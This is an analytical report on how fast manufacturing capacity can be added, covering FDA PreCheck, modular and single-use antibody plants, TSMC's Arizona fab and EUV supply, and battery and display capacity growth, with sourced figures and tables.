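It also takes on the plant's existing problems. In 2025 the FDA refused to approve medicines from two other companies, Regeneron and Scholar Rock, because of inspection findings at the former Catalent plant in Bloomington, Indiana. When several companies share a plant, one bad inspection can hold up all of their products.

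Lilly has relied more on new plants. It announced one in Concord, North Carolina, in January 2022 and started production there around the end of 2024. BioSpace's *Eli Lilly and Regeneron among 7 companies picked for FDA PreCheck pilot* reports that Lilly recently committed another $4.5 billion to two sites in Lebanon, Indiana, including a plant for the active ingredients of its obesity medicines. Lilly has also developed orforglipron, a small-molecule GLP-1 tablet. It needs no pens or sterile filling, so production should be easier to expand.

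### PreCheck

One of the Lebanon plants is in PreCheck, an FDA programme for new drug plants in the United States. The agency proposed it in August 2025 and changed it after industry comments, as BioSpace's *FDA sets Feb. 1 launch date for PreCheck pilot* reported. More than 80 companies or sites applied in February 2026, and the FDA chose seven on 29 June.

PreCheck lets the FDA start reviewing a plant before the company has applied to make any particular medicine there. In the first phase, the company submits a file about the facility, and the agency comments on it while the plant is under construction. In the second, before the company files its drug application, the two meet to settle problems with the plant and perhaps arrange an earlier inspection. Normally a company may learn of a serious fault only after building the plant and making its validation batches, when the fault is most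 expensive to fix.

The PreCheck programme doesn't change the proof that a medicine needs. The FDA says that selection doesn't guarantee faster approval or a good inspection. Validation batches will take as long to make as before, and stability samples will need just as long in storage. At a meeting in October 2025, drug companies called the programme welcome but insufficient.

Each company can enter only one site in the pilot, but the FDA considers whether designs could serve as "replicable templates" for further plants. The agency might review a second plant faster if it already knows the design. It hasn't promised to, and the pilot is too small to show how much time such a design would save.

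To speed up reviews, the FDA also offers priority to some generic drugs made and tested in the United States, according to FDA (2026). It has also proposed, for 2028 to 2032, meeting with companies about a plant three to six months before they file, and giving at least 60 days' notice of inspections tied to new applications, Mondaq reports.

A separate voucher scheme promises decisions on selected medicines in one or two months. But Aboulenein reports in *FDA launches program to boost domestic drug manufacturing* that the agency delayed two of the first reviews after its scientists raised concerns about safety and effectiveness. PreCheck could face similar delays if a plant's first batches raise questions that earlier meetings couldn't have answered. The agency was due to begin work with the seven companies in July 2026, so it's too early to tell whether their plants will open sooner.

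## Do modular and single-use drug plants save time?

The FDA's PreCheck programme is meant to speed up reviews of new drug plants, while equipment makers promise faster construction. When the American company GE Healthcare launched KUBio, a prefabricated antibody plant, it promised delivery in 14 to 18 months instead of the usual 24 to 36, according to CenterWatch's *GE Healthcare launches modular biopharmaceutical factory, KUBio*. The first large KUBio opened in the Chinese city of Wuhan in 2016, but it didn't get a licence to make a medicine for sale until August 2022.

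### Modules, standard designs and plastic bags

Suppliers often sell three ideas together, although a company can use any of them alone.

Prefabricated modules save time during construction. While builders prepare the site, a factory makes pieces of the building, fits them with pipes and air systems, and tests them. If preparing the site takes eight months and making the modules takes nine, doing both at once takes nine months instead of 17.

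A standard design saves time before construction starts, because engineers have already done most of the drawings when the customer places the order.

Single-use equipment saves time later, during fitting and validation. Cells grow in a sterile plastic bag, which staff throw away after each batch. A steel tank needs pipework for cleaning and steam, and the company has to prove that cleaning removes every harmful trace of the last batch. Bags make most of that proof unnecessary and let the company switch between medicines faster. But the company has to check that chemicals from the plastic don't get into the medicine, and it still has to make validation batches.

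G-CON, a company in Texas, sells prefabricated clean rooms rather than whole plants. Each room has its own air system and stands inside an ordinary hall, so a customer can add rooms one at a time. Pfizer used one for a small tablet line installed in Groton, Connecticut, in 2015. The delivery times G-CON advertises are the company's own figures, and they leave out the time for the customer's validation and approval.

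### Four KUBio plants in China

GE Healthcare's life-science business, which sold the KUBio plants, became a separate company called Cytiva in 2020.

| Customer and city | Order | Plant ready | First approval to make a medicine for sale | Tank capacity (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JHL Biotech, Wuhan | About 18 months before opening | 2016 | August 2022 | Several tanks of 2,000 |
| Pfizer, Hangzhou | About 2016 | 2018 | – | 4,000 |
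| BeiGene, Guangzhou | Announced September 2018 | 2019 (planned) | April 2021 | 8,000 |
| Lonza, Guangzhou | 2018 | January 2021 | – | 6,000 |

The modules for JHL's plant left Europe in 2015 with 80 to 90% of their equipment already inside, according to *Pills on Wheels* (Mckechnie, 2015), an article on GE's own website. Cytiva, the seller, says in *The story of JHL* that its team turned 62 modules into a watertight building in eight days. CPHI Online's *JHL Biotech opens innovative biosimilars manufacturing facility in China* puts the whole project at 18 months, but that figure also comes from the seller and its customer.

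Qualification took up only part of the six years that followed. The plant, by then renamed Chime Biologics, also needed a medicine close to approval. It worked with Lepu Biopharma on a cancer antibody for 18 months before getting the licence (Chime Biologics, 2022).

BeiGene, a cancer-drug company, is a better test because it already had an approved antibody, tislelizumab, which the German company Boehringer Ingelheim was making for it. Cytiva (2018) announced the KUBio order in September 2018, and BioSpectrum Asia (2018) reported that the plant was due to operate in 2019. Chinese regulators approved production there in April 2021, 31 months after the announcement. The full project took longer because BeiGene had started work on the site in 2017, according to Fierce Pharma's *BeiGene's massive biologics plant in China wins first commercial manufacturing nod*.

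If the plant was ready by the end of 2019, approval took at least another 15 months. Transferring an antibody into an existing plant can take about that long from the first practice batch to the first release, so prefabrication doesn't seem to have shortened this stage.

Lonza expected its KUBio plant to make batches under drug-manufacturing rules by 2020, according to the trade magazine GEN. Cytiva handed the plant over in January 2021 and said the project had taken less than two years from the choice of site and finished within the expected time (Cytiva, 2021). But Lonza had ordered the plant in 2018, and at handover its first batch was still months away. The pandemic had disrupted building work and deliveries.

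Pfizer and Lonza soon gave up their plants. Pfizer stopped developing its copies of existing antibodies for China and sold the Hangzhou plant in 2021, according to CPHI Online's *Pfizer to sell Chinese biologics manufacturing facility to WuXi*. In January 2024, less than three years after opening its plant, Lonza announced that it would close it, and later sold it to Joinn Biologics. Building a plant quickly doesn't help much if the owner has too little to make in it, though the plant may be easier to sell to a company that has enough.

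### Amgen's Singapore plant beside a steel one

Amgen, an American biotechnology company, has built both kinds of plant, so its record allows a comparison within one company.

| | Steel tanks, Rhode Island | Single-use, Singapore | Single-use, Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | November 2001 | Early 2013 | July 2018 |
| Building finished | – | November 2014 | 2020 |
| Licence or full operation | September 2005 | 2017 | 2022 (planned) |
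| Floor space (square feet) | More than 500,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Cost | More than $1.1 billion | $200 million | Up to $200 million |

Amgen says it built the Singapore plant in half the time a conventional plant takes, at a quarter of the capital cost and with a third of the operating expense (Stanton, 2017, *Amgen*). JTC, Singapore's industrial land agency, says construction took 15 months from groundbreaking. Fierce Pharma's *Amgen opens $200M continuous purification plant in Singapore* gives dates that imply closer to two years, perhaps because they include earlier site work or later fitting.

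The licence took much longer. Regulators, including the FDA, approved the plant for commercial production in 2017, according to Amgen's *Biomanufacturing Evolves With Environmental Benefits*. That was about four years after work began, compared with 46 months from the start of work to the FDA licence for the steel plant. By that measure, Amgen apparently saved no time, though it saved a great deal of money.

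The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Singapore plant. It was Amgen's first in Asia and used new equipment, and an Amgen executive told JTC that some of the suppliers were immature. The steel plant, by contrast, made an arthritis medicine that Amgen was already producing at an older plant on the same campus. The second single-use plant should have had an easier start because it repeated the Singapore design. But Amgen took at least 17 months to finish it, and Pharmaceutical Technology did not expect it to be fully operational until 2022, at least three and a half years after groundbreaking.

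A much smaller plant can match a conventional plant's output if its cells make more antibody per litre, because it then needs less tank space. A 2,000-litre single-use bag with ten grams per litre holds 20 kilograms of antibody, as much as a 20,000-litre tank with one gram per litre. A company could also grow the better cells in steel tanks, so Amgen's savings come partly from the cells rather than the bags.

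### Containers in Kigali

BioNTech, the German company that developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer, began work in January 2021 on the "BioNTainer", an mRNA vaccine line in container-sized modules. It broke ground for the first plant in Kigali, Rwanda, in June 2022. According to DW's *BioNTech builds vaccine factory in Rwanda*, the company expected the containers to arrive late that year and vaccine production to start 12 to 18 months later, which would have been mid-2024 at the latest.

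The first container arrived at BioNTech's Rwanda site in March 2023. That December, BioNTech said it was spending $150 million on the site and aimed to start production in 2025 (Reuters, 2023). It planned to make test batches that year to validate the process, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *BioNTech Hits Milestone with mRNA Vaccine Facility in Rwanda* (2023). In October 2025, 31 months after the first container arrived, BioNTech was still working on construction, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *BioNTech to build Africa’s first commercial mRNA vaccine facility* (2025).

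The containers were only part of the project. BioNTech describes a six-building site, including a production hall that took four cranes to build, and it also had to train local specialists. The company has no approved malaria or tuberculosis vaccine to make there, and demand for its COVID-19 vaccine has fallen so far that it is closing three plants in Germany and one in Singapore. BioSpace's *BioNTech moves to close multiple manufacturing plants, affecting 1,860 jobs* does not list Kigali among the closures. With so little demand, BioNTech has less reason to hurry, so the delay is weak evidence against the containers.

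### The limits of a plastic bag

Most large single-use tanks hold 2,000 litres, while steel tanks commonly hold 10,000 litres or more. The Spanish company mAbxience ordered a 4,000-litre single-use tank, according to Goodwin (2021), but a taller bag puts more pressure on its seams, is harder to install and loses more medicine if it leaks. Other parts of the plant don't shrink with the tanks. Art Hewig, who led purification development at Amgen, told Stanton's conference audience that the areas for preparing growth medium and buffers (the salt solutions used in purification) stayed at their "enormous conventional" size.

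Companies that need a lot of one medicine therefore still buy steel tanks. BeiGene's Guangzhou site now has 25,000 litres of single-use capacity and 40,000 litres in steel tanks, according to BeiGene's *Guangzhou Manufacturing Site*. In the year it gave up its KUBio, Lonza bought a plant in Vacaville, California, with about 330,000 litres. The plant will cost about $1.8 billion with planned upgrades, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lonza Completes $1.2-Bn Acquisition of Biologics Mfg Facility from Roche*. That is about $5,400 per litre, compared with $87,500 for Pfizer's Hangzhou plant, which cost $350 million for 4,000 litres. Vacaville was second-hand and Pfizer's price covered filling lines and much else, but those differences probably don't explain all of a sixteenfold gap. These figures also don't clearly show the 25 to 50% saving that GE advertised for the Hangzhou plant.

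Single-use plants also depend on regular deliveries from a few suppliers, mainly Cytiva, Sartorius, Thermo Fisher and Merck of Germany. A bag from one maker may not fit another's frame, and a drugmaker that changes the plastic has to repeat its tests with the medicine.

This became a serious problem between 2020 and 2022, when makers of COVID-19 vaccines all wanted the same bags and filters. The US government gave its own vaccine programmes priority, and other customers sometimes waited a year or more. In 2021 the Serum Institute of India complained that American restrictions threatened its supply, and the vaccine maker Novavax blamed shortages of bags and filters for delays. Steel plants also need filters, but single-use plants need a new bag for every batch as well.

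### Ten small tanks or one large one

Suppose a company wants 20,000 litres of capacity for an antibody. It can buy one steel tank of that size or ten single-use tanks of 2,000 litres. Each litre yields 3.5 grams of purified antibody, and each tank completes 20 batches a year. Either choice eventually produces

20,000 × 3.5 × 20 = 1.4 million grams, or 1,400 kilograms a year.

The company starts selling the steel tank's output 48 months after the decision. It starts selling output from the first two single-use tanks after 30 months, and adds two more tanks every six months. These dates are illustrative and don't account for the ramp-up in production.

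| Months after the decision | Single-use output (kg) | Steel output (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 30–36 | 140 | 0 |
| 36–42 | 280 | 0 |
| 42–48 | 420 | 0 |
| 48–54 | 560 | 700 |
| Each later half-year | 700 | 700 |

By month 54 the small tanks have produced 1,400 kilograms and the large one 700. The company can also stop adding small tanks if demand is lower than expected, but it has to pay for the whole steel tank at the start. It loses seven kilograms instead of 70 when a small-tank batch is contaminated, but it should expect ten times as many contaminated batches because it runs ten times as many.

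The small tanks cost more to run because much of the work is the same for a batch of any size. If staff, records and tests cost $300,000 per batch, the company pays $60 million a year for 200 small batches and $6 million for 20 large ones. New bags add to the difference. After a few years of steady demand, the extra running cost could easily outweigh the value of the early start.

A company that adds tanks of the same size also doesn't have to show that its cells behave the same way in a larger tank, which Genzyme failed to do with Myozyme. Chime expanded this way in Wuhan in 2026, when it opened a second plant with eight 2,000-litre tanks, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

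### When a faster building helps

Prefabrication moves the bottleneck from construction to qualification and approval. If design and construction take 36 months and qualification and approval take 24, halving the first phase shortens the project from 60 months to 42, a saving of 30%. Further gains in construction would save less, because 24 of the remaining 42 months are spent on qualification and approval. Single-use equipment can shorten those 24 months a little by removing cleaning validation, but BeiGene's and Amgen's records suggest that most of that time remains.

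The saved months are most useful to a company like BeiGene, which has an approved medicine, a process that works at the same tank size and customers waiting. The medicine reaches patients sooner only if the company has staff and test methods ready when the building is finished.

A quicker plant may not bring forward the first sale of a medicine still in trials, because the trials often take longer than construction. The benefit in that case is that the company can delay spending the money. Cytiva argues that a conventional plant forces companies to invest three or four years ahead, when a drug may still be in mid-stage trials. A company that can wait another year or so for results will sometimes learn that it doesn't need the plant.

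## Why are leading-edge chip fabs harder to copy?

A leading-edge chip fab makes processors of the newest generation or one close to it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by firms such as Apple and Nvidia, is the largest operator of these fabs. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up production. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC is investing $65 billion in its first three Arizona fabs, or about $22 billion each.

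| | Leading-edge chip fab | Battery-cell plant | Display fab | Antibody plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Focus Taiwan: about $22 billion each in Arizona | CATL: €7.34 billion planned for Debrecen | Display Daily: at least $3.9 billion for BOE's Wuhan fab | Amgen: $200 million in Singapore |
| Build time | TSMC: two to three years | Volkswagen: nearly three and a half years to first cells at Salzgitter | BOE: two years to first panel in Hefei | JTC: 15 months for Amgen's Singapore building |
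| Ramp | TSMC: one to two years | IEA: can exceed five years | BOE: a little over a year in Hefei | – |

A leading-edge chip fab costs far more than the other factories, but it isn't clearly slower to build or fill. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of chips, because TSMC has a working process and more orders than it can meet, whereas many battery plants filled slowly for lack of customers. Even so, a company that already runs a good fab doesn't seem to need many more years for another. The difficulty is more apparent in the price and in how few companies can do it.

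### Many steps, small dirt and a long wait

A chip maker builds up patterned films much as a display maker does, but a leading-edge chip has dozens of layers. Losses multiply across production steps, and making these layers takes many hundreds of steps, or more than a thousand for some advanced chips, compared with up to 140 for a battery cell.

The patterns are also much finer than in the other industries. The thinnest wires on a leading-edge chip are only some 10 to 20 nanometres wide, while parts of the transistors in a television screen are more than a hundred times as wide. A name such as "3-nanometre" now identifies a generation of the process, called a node, and no longer gives the size of any particular part.

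The finer a chip's patterns, the smaller the particles that can ruin it. In a common model, the number of particles of size x falls as 1/x³, so the total number larger than x is proportional to 1/x². Halving the smallest harmful size therefore quadruples the number of particles that can ruin a chip. A clean room that was good enough for one node may be too dirty for the next.

A wafer takes about three months to go through a leading-edge fab. If engineers change an early step and have to wait for finished chips to see the result, they can run only four such experiments a year, one after another. They save time by running many experiments at once and by sending test wafers through only a few steps, but some faults appear only when all the layers are present. Production continues in the meantime. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month has about 60,000 unfinished wafers inside it, and an early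 fault that showed up only in the final test could affect them all. An antibody batch takes almost two months, so drug makers also have to wait for results, but they have far fewer steps to search when something goes wrong.

Machines of the same model also differ slightly. Suppose a fab has two machines for each of 20 critical steps. A wafer can then take any of about a million routes (2²⁰), and engineers can't test them all. They have to make the machines so alike that the route doesn't matter. For the most demanding layers, a fab can send each wafer back to the same machine so that the machine's small errors repeat and the layers still line up, but wafers may then have to queue. Semiconductor Digest describes a large fab with 2,000 machines and an average of 50 pipe and cable connections to each, so builders have to get about 100,000 connections right.

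A fab also needs a suitable site and reliable supplies. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), fabs have to stand well away from motorways, airports and railways because their machines are so sensitive to vibration. The paper cites an estimate that a modern fab uses about five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day. Rinsing water has to be far purer than drinking water, since anything dissolved in it could stay on the wafer. Chemicals and gases have to be similarly pure, and a new site may have to get them from suppliers that have never served such a fab. Power cuts are also expensive. A grid failure in Texas in February 2021 shut several chip factories for weeks and cost Samsung more than $270 million.

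### EUV machines from one company

Lithography machines project the patterns onto the wafer. The half-width of the finest repeating pattern that one exposure can print is roughly

k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k depends on the rest of the process. Take k = 0.3. An older machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35 can print about 43 nanometres. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, can print about 12.

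Without EUV, a chip maker has to build up a fine pattern from several coarser ones, each lined up with the last. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that a 7-nanometre chip can take up to 34 patterning steps this way, compared with nine using EUV. SMIC, a Chinese chip maker that export controls prevent from buying EUV machines, has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei without them. This method takes much longer, and outsiders don't know whether its yield is high enough to be profitable.

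ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, which can cost $300 million each, RTÉ reports. ASML (2026) expected to have capacity for about 65 of its standard "low-NA" machines in 2026 and planned to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* forecasts capacity for about 85 machines in 2027, nearly all of it already booked, and perhaps 110 in 2028. At 30% growth a year, output would double in about 2.6 years.

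Even that is too slow for ASML's customers. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026)). Some customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Memory makers compete for the same machines and accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue that quarter.

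ASML is expanding its capacity to build EUV machines by shortening its tests and using clean-room space for production instead of research, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. It also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, so chip output can grow faster than the number of new machines suggests. But upgrades don't help a company that has no EUV machines, and a newcomer has to wait behind TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers to get them.

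### Build times by region

VerWey compared the start of construction with the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

New fabs took 682 days on average worldwide, slightly less than BOE needed for its first panel in Hefei. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642 and China 675. These averages mix large and small fabs, and a plant for simple car chips counts as much as a leading-edge one. Only 22 such fabs started production in the United States in the 2010s, so a few slow projects could have raised the American average a good deal.

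Inexperienced builders may explain more of the American delay than permits do. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* says the United States had seen no large-scale fab construction for more than 20 years, and that few of its builders had the necessary skills. VerWey blames permits for part of the delay, and CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* singles out those under the Clean Air Act. But VerWey measures build times from the start of construction, which leaves out most of the wait for permits.

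Semiconductor Digest reports a wider gap in build times, with about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan, 38 for fabs in the United States and 34 for those in Europe. The American figure includes permits and design, but the Taiwanese one may not. Construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while the machines cost about the same. VerWey puts the building at 20 to 40% of a new fab's capital cost, so doubling the building cost would make the whole fab 20 to 40% more expensive.

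### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and broke ground near Phoenix in 2021. Trial production began in April 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs*, and volume production began in the fourth quarter. The fab took about three years from groundbreaking to make its first chips, compared with the two and a half years that VerWey found for American fabs in the 2010s.

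TSMC first planned full production in Arizona for 2024, then moved it to 2025 because of a shortage of skilled labour. When production started in late 2024, TSMC's annual report called it "earlier than scheduled", but it was earlier only than the revised schedule. insideHPC's *TSMC in Arizona Announces Higher Yields than Fabs in Taiwan* (2024) mentions reports of a year's delay in construction, disputes between workers and managers, and a lack of Americans with chip-making skills. These causes are hard to separate, since inexperienced workers and managers used to Taiwanese builders could easily have made each other's problems worse.

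The yield was much better than this start suggested. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, told a webinar that the share of usable chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to a participant quoted by Fortune (2024). Volume production was just beginning, so the figure may describe a fairly small number of wafers that got a lot of attention. TSMC later claimed only "a yield comparable to our fabs in Taiwan". By contrast, LG's first battery plant in Europe was scrapping more than a fifth of its cells a year after completion.

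So a company can copy an advanced fab on another continent, with largely new staff, and match the original's yield almost at once. TSMC has an interest in claiming this, but its customers would notice if the chips were bad or scarce.

TSMC's Arizona fab succeeded, but it was expensive. TSMC stood to receive $6.6 billion in American government grants, $5 billion in loans and a 25% tax credit. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) puts the site's operating losses at about $1.25 billion over the four years before its first profit. TSMC said in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected its overseas fabs together to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. On its 2025 revenue of $122 billion, two to three points would be $2.4 to $3.7 billion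 a year. TSMC also sent experienced people from Taiwan to set up machines and train the new staff, but these figures don't measure how their absence affected the fabs in Taiwan.

TSMC expects to start volume production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027, about a year earlier than planned, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). Hartware attributes the earlier start to experience with local suppliers, rules and project management. It reports that TSMC has cut construction time abroad from about six quarters to four or five, but also that the first American fab took up to three years. These figures probably cover different stages of the work.

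TSMC said in January 2026 that it had finished building its second Arizona fab, more than a year and a half before volume production was due. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company would not start moving in the machines until the fourth quarter.

### A copy of last year's process

Arizona was an easier test because TSMC copied a process it already knew well. The first fab uses N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometre process. When the fab reached volume production, fabs in Taiwan had been making 3-nanometre chips (N3) for two years. The next node, N2, followed at the end of 2025, and TSMC plans to start A14 in 2028, so a new node arrives about every three years.

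If a company starts building a second fab on the day a node enters production, the copy reaches full output three to five years later, when the next node is already in production or about to be. Battery plants also become outdated, but buyers of ordinary car batteries may accept cells designed five years ago, whereas makers of the best phones and AI chips usually want the newest node.

TSMC keeps its newest node in Taiwan because, Wei said, production has to work closely with research and development while it is ramping up. The newest process can still be copied within Taiwan, where the company has been ramping N2 at the same time in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, at opposite ends of the island. Engineers can travel between those two sites in a few hours, but trips to Arizona are much harder to arrange.

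Ageing is also less of a problem when chips are scarce. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, but in 2026 it was building several new N3 fabs. One was due to start production in 2028, more than five years after the node's debut. TSMC was also converting machines from its 5-nanometre lines to N3, so an old fab can handle some of a newer process without being completely replaced.

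### What is hard and what is scarce

Some of the difficulty would remain even if machines, money and trained people were plentiful. A wafer would still take three months to go through all the steps, and engineers would still have to match thousands of machines and find faults too small to see with an ordinary microscope. TSMC says that capacity for N2 costs substantially more per wafer than capacity for N3, and that A14 will cost more again, so this kind of difficulty is growing.

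The shortages of EUV machines and of builders who have put up a fab before would ease, and both are already easing slowly. According to Wallstreetcn, TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way, with 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants to come in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. A company couldn't plan so many if each copy required exceptional skill. But TSMC's experienced engineers must still be spread thin, as CATL's and LG's were when those companies opened several lines at once.

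Few companies have a process worth copying, partly because one is so hard to develop. Only TSMC and its main rivals, Samsung and Intel, are close to the leading edge. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. TSMC spent $30 billion on research over the last five years, and each node builds on what it learned from earlier ones. A newcomer would have to repeat most of that work, license a process or persuade one of the three to run its fab.

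Elon Musk's planned Terafab, which he wants to produce a million wafers a month, may test how hard leading-edge fabs are to copy. KrASIA reported that TSMC's Wei told shareholders in June 2026 that it would take a long time and that he would "only say 'good luck'". Wei had reason to sound doubtful about a possible competitor. By October, TSMC was in talks about using some of Terafab's capacity, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used.

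## How fast has battery and display capacity grown?

Like TSMC, battery and display makers run many construction projects at once, so their industries can double capacity in less time than it takes to build and fill one plant. World capacity for making lithium-ion batteries grew by about 30% in 2025, according to the IEA, a rate that would double it in 2.6 years. CATL doubled its capacity about every ten months between 2020 and 2022.

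### Batteries around the world

The growth rates in this table are the IEA's. The last two rows count batteries installed in electric vehicles, so they measure what customers bought.

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World nameplate capacity, 2025 | About 30% | 2.6 years |
| China | Just over 25% | About 3 years |
| European Union and United States | About 50% | 1.7 years |
| Outside the largest producing regions | Almost 100% | Just over 1 year |
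| Electric-vehicle batteries, 2020–2025 | More than sevenfold | Under 1.8 years |
| Electric-vehicle batteries, 2025 alone | Almost 30% | About 2.7 years |

The regions with the least capacity grew fastest, mainly because they started from so little. China's capacity grew 25% in a year to more than 3,200 gigawatt-hours at the end of 2025, which means it added about 640. The EU grew at twice that rate but added only 80 to 90 gigawatt-hours, reaching 240 to 280. Capacity nearly doubled in the regions that had the least, where a few projects can greatly change the growth rate. The IEA attributes much of that increase to one British plant, in Sunderland, and to investments in Southeast Asia.

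Growth in sales of electric-vehicle batteries slowed in 2025. If sales rose sevenfold in five years and by 30% in the last, they doubled about every 1.6 years from 2020 to 2024. Companies worldwide still added roughly 900 gigawatt-hours of battery manufacturing capacity in 2025, almost three times what CATL added in its two fastest years.

### CATL's fastest two years

CATL's growth has been uneven. The 2019 and 2020 rows below come from its annual reports for those years, *2019 年年度报告* (2020) and *2020 年年度报告* (2021). The research firm Rho Motion gives capacity and utilisation for 2021, and the electric-car site 42HOW gives capacity and output for 2022. For 2025, capacity comes from CATL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and utilisation from Battery-Tech Network's *How CATL’s 2025 Financial Record and Chemistry Strategy Could Reshape the Global*. Output for 2021 and 2025 is capacity multiplied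 by utilisation.

| Year | Capacity (GWh) | Output (GWh) | Utilisation | Capacity doubling time (years) | Output doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 26 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 53 | 47 | 89% | – | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 69 | 52 | 75% | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 2021 | 170 | 162 | 95% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 390 | 325 | 83% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 676 | 516 | 76% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 772 | 748 | 97% | 5.2 | 1.9 |

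Each doubling time is based on growth since the row above. From 2019 to 2025, CATL's capacity doubled about every 1.6 years.

From 2020 to 2022, CATL's capacity grew 5.6-fold, doubling every 0.8 years. Sales grew almost as fast. The Chinese broker Huajin Securities (2023) reports that CATL's sales of vehicle batteries rose from 44 to 242 gigawatt-hours over the same two years.

CATL prepared for this growth in 2020, when the Chinese market for vehicle batteries grew by only 2%. That summer the company raised almost 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) from investors and set aside 12.5 billion of it for three plant projects, which it planned to have ready between December 2021 and April 2022. By the end of 2020 it had 77.5 gigawatt-hours of capacity under construction, more than it had in operation.

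CATL had 170 gigawatt-hours of capacity in operation and 140 under construction at the end of 2021. Finishing everything under construction would have brought the total to 310, but CATL reported 390 for 2022. It may have started and finished some lines within the year, got more out of existing ones or bought capacity from another company. Higher output from existing lines would be weak evidence of how quickly CATL can build new plants.

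The dates are also approximate. Rho Motion gives the 170 gigawatt-hours as capacity on 31 December 2021. If capacity had grown steadily from 69 to 170 during the year, it would have averaged about 120, too little for the 162 gigawatt-hours of batteries CATL made. Either most of the new lines started early in the year or CATL counts the capacity available over the whole year. In the second case, the fastest growth ran roughly from mid-2020 to mid-2022, but the doubling time would be about the same.

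### When capacity and output disagree

CATL's capacity grew by 30% in 2020 but its output by only 9%. At those rates, capacity would double in 2.6 years, while output would take almost eight. The difference came from weak demand. CATL's stock of unsold batteries rose by 35% that year even though the company was using only three-quarters of its capacity.

In 2025, by contrast, capacity grew by 14%, a rate that would take more than five years to double it, while output grew by about 45%, fast enough to double in less than two. CATL had spare capacity left over from 2024 and filled most of it before adding much more. A forecaster who looked only at capacity could have wrongly concluded that the boom was ending.

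World figures for 2025 show a smaller gap in the same direction. CATL cites estimates from SNE Research, a Korean firm, that electric vehicles used 1,187 gigawatt-hours of batteries and manufacturers shipped another 550 for energy storage. Their total rose by about 44%, while world capacity rose by 30%.

Even so, the total of about 1,740 gigawatt-hours was only 43% of capacity at the end of the year. CATL's plants were nearly full, and without its sales and capacity the share falls to about a third. This is a rough estimate, because it leaves out batteries for phones and laptops and counts plants that had only just opened. But most battery makers clearly had far more nominal capacity than they were using.

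The United States had an especially wide gap between battery manufacturing capacity and demand. Its capacity grew by about 50% in 2025, while battery deployment in electric vehicles stagnated. Energy storage, which made up a third of American battery deployment, could use only part of the new capacity.

Subsidies helped pay for plants that companies might not otherwise have built. LG Energy Solution's annual capital spending tripled from about $3 billion in 2021 to $9 billion in 2024, with much of the money going to North America. LG and Panasonic's battery business would both have made operating losses in 2024 without American tax credits, according to the IEA. Subsidised plants are good evidence of how fast companies can build, but not of how fast an industry could grow if it had to finance each plant from the profits of earlier ones.

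Trade rules can also leave plants idle. Chinese companies' electric-car plants ran at about 20% of capacity in Thailand in 2025 and at less than 15% in Indonesia, according to the IEA. Both countries had waived import duties for carmakers that invested locally, so a company could build a plant there and still sell imported cars. Most of those waivers ended in late 2025, and the IEA expects the plants to be busier in 2026.

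### Displays: a small base again

Display capacity is best measured by the area of glass that fabs can process, because sheets differ in size. A Gen 10.5 sheet has 1.8 times the area of a Gen 8.5 sheet. BOE's first Gen 10.5 fab, designed for 120,000 sheets a month, was due to enter mass production in early 2018. By March 2021, BOE and TCL had four such fabs in production, designed for a total of 420,000 sheets, or about 4.2 million square metres of glass, a month. Their combined design capacity had doubled about every 1.7 years.

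That is about as fast as American and European battery capacity grew in 2025, and it is misleading for the same reason. Hendy calculated that the Gen 10 fabs then planned could increase the industry's large-panel capacity by up to 60%. If that figure refers to all 735,000 sheets a month in the plans he cites, the four Chinese fabs added about 34%. If that growth was spread over the four years from 2017 to 2021, the industry's capacity would double in a little over nine years at the same rate. This estimate leaves out other new fabs, which would shorten the time, and closures, which would lengthen it.

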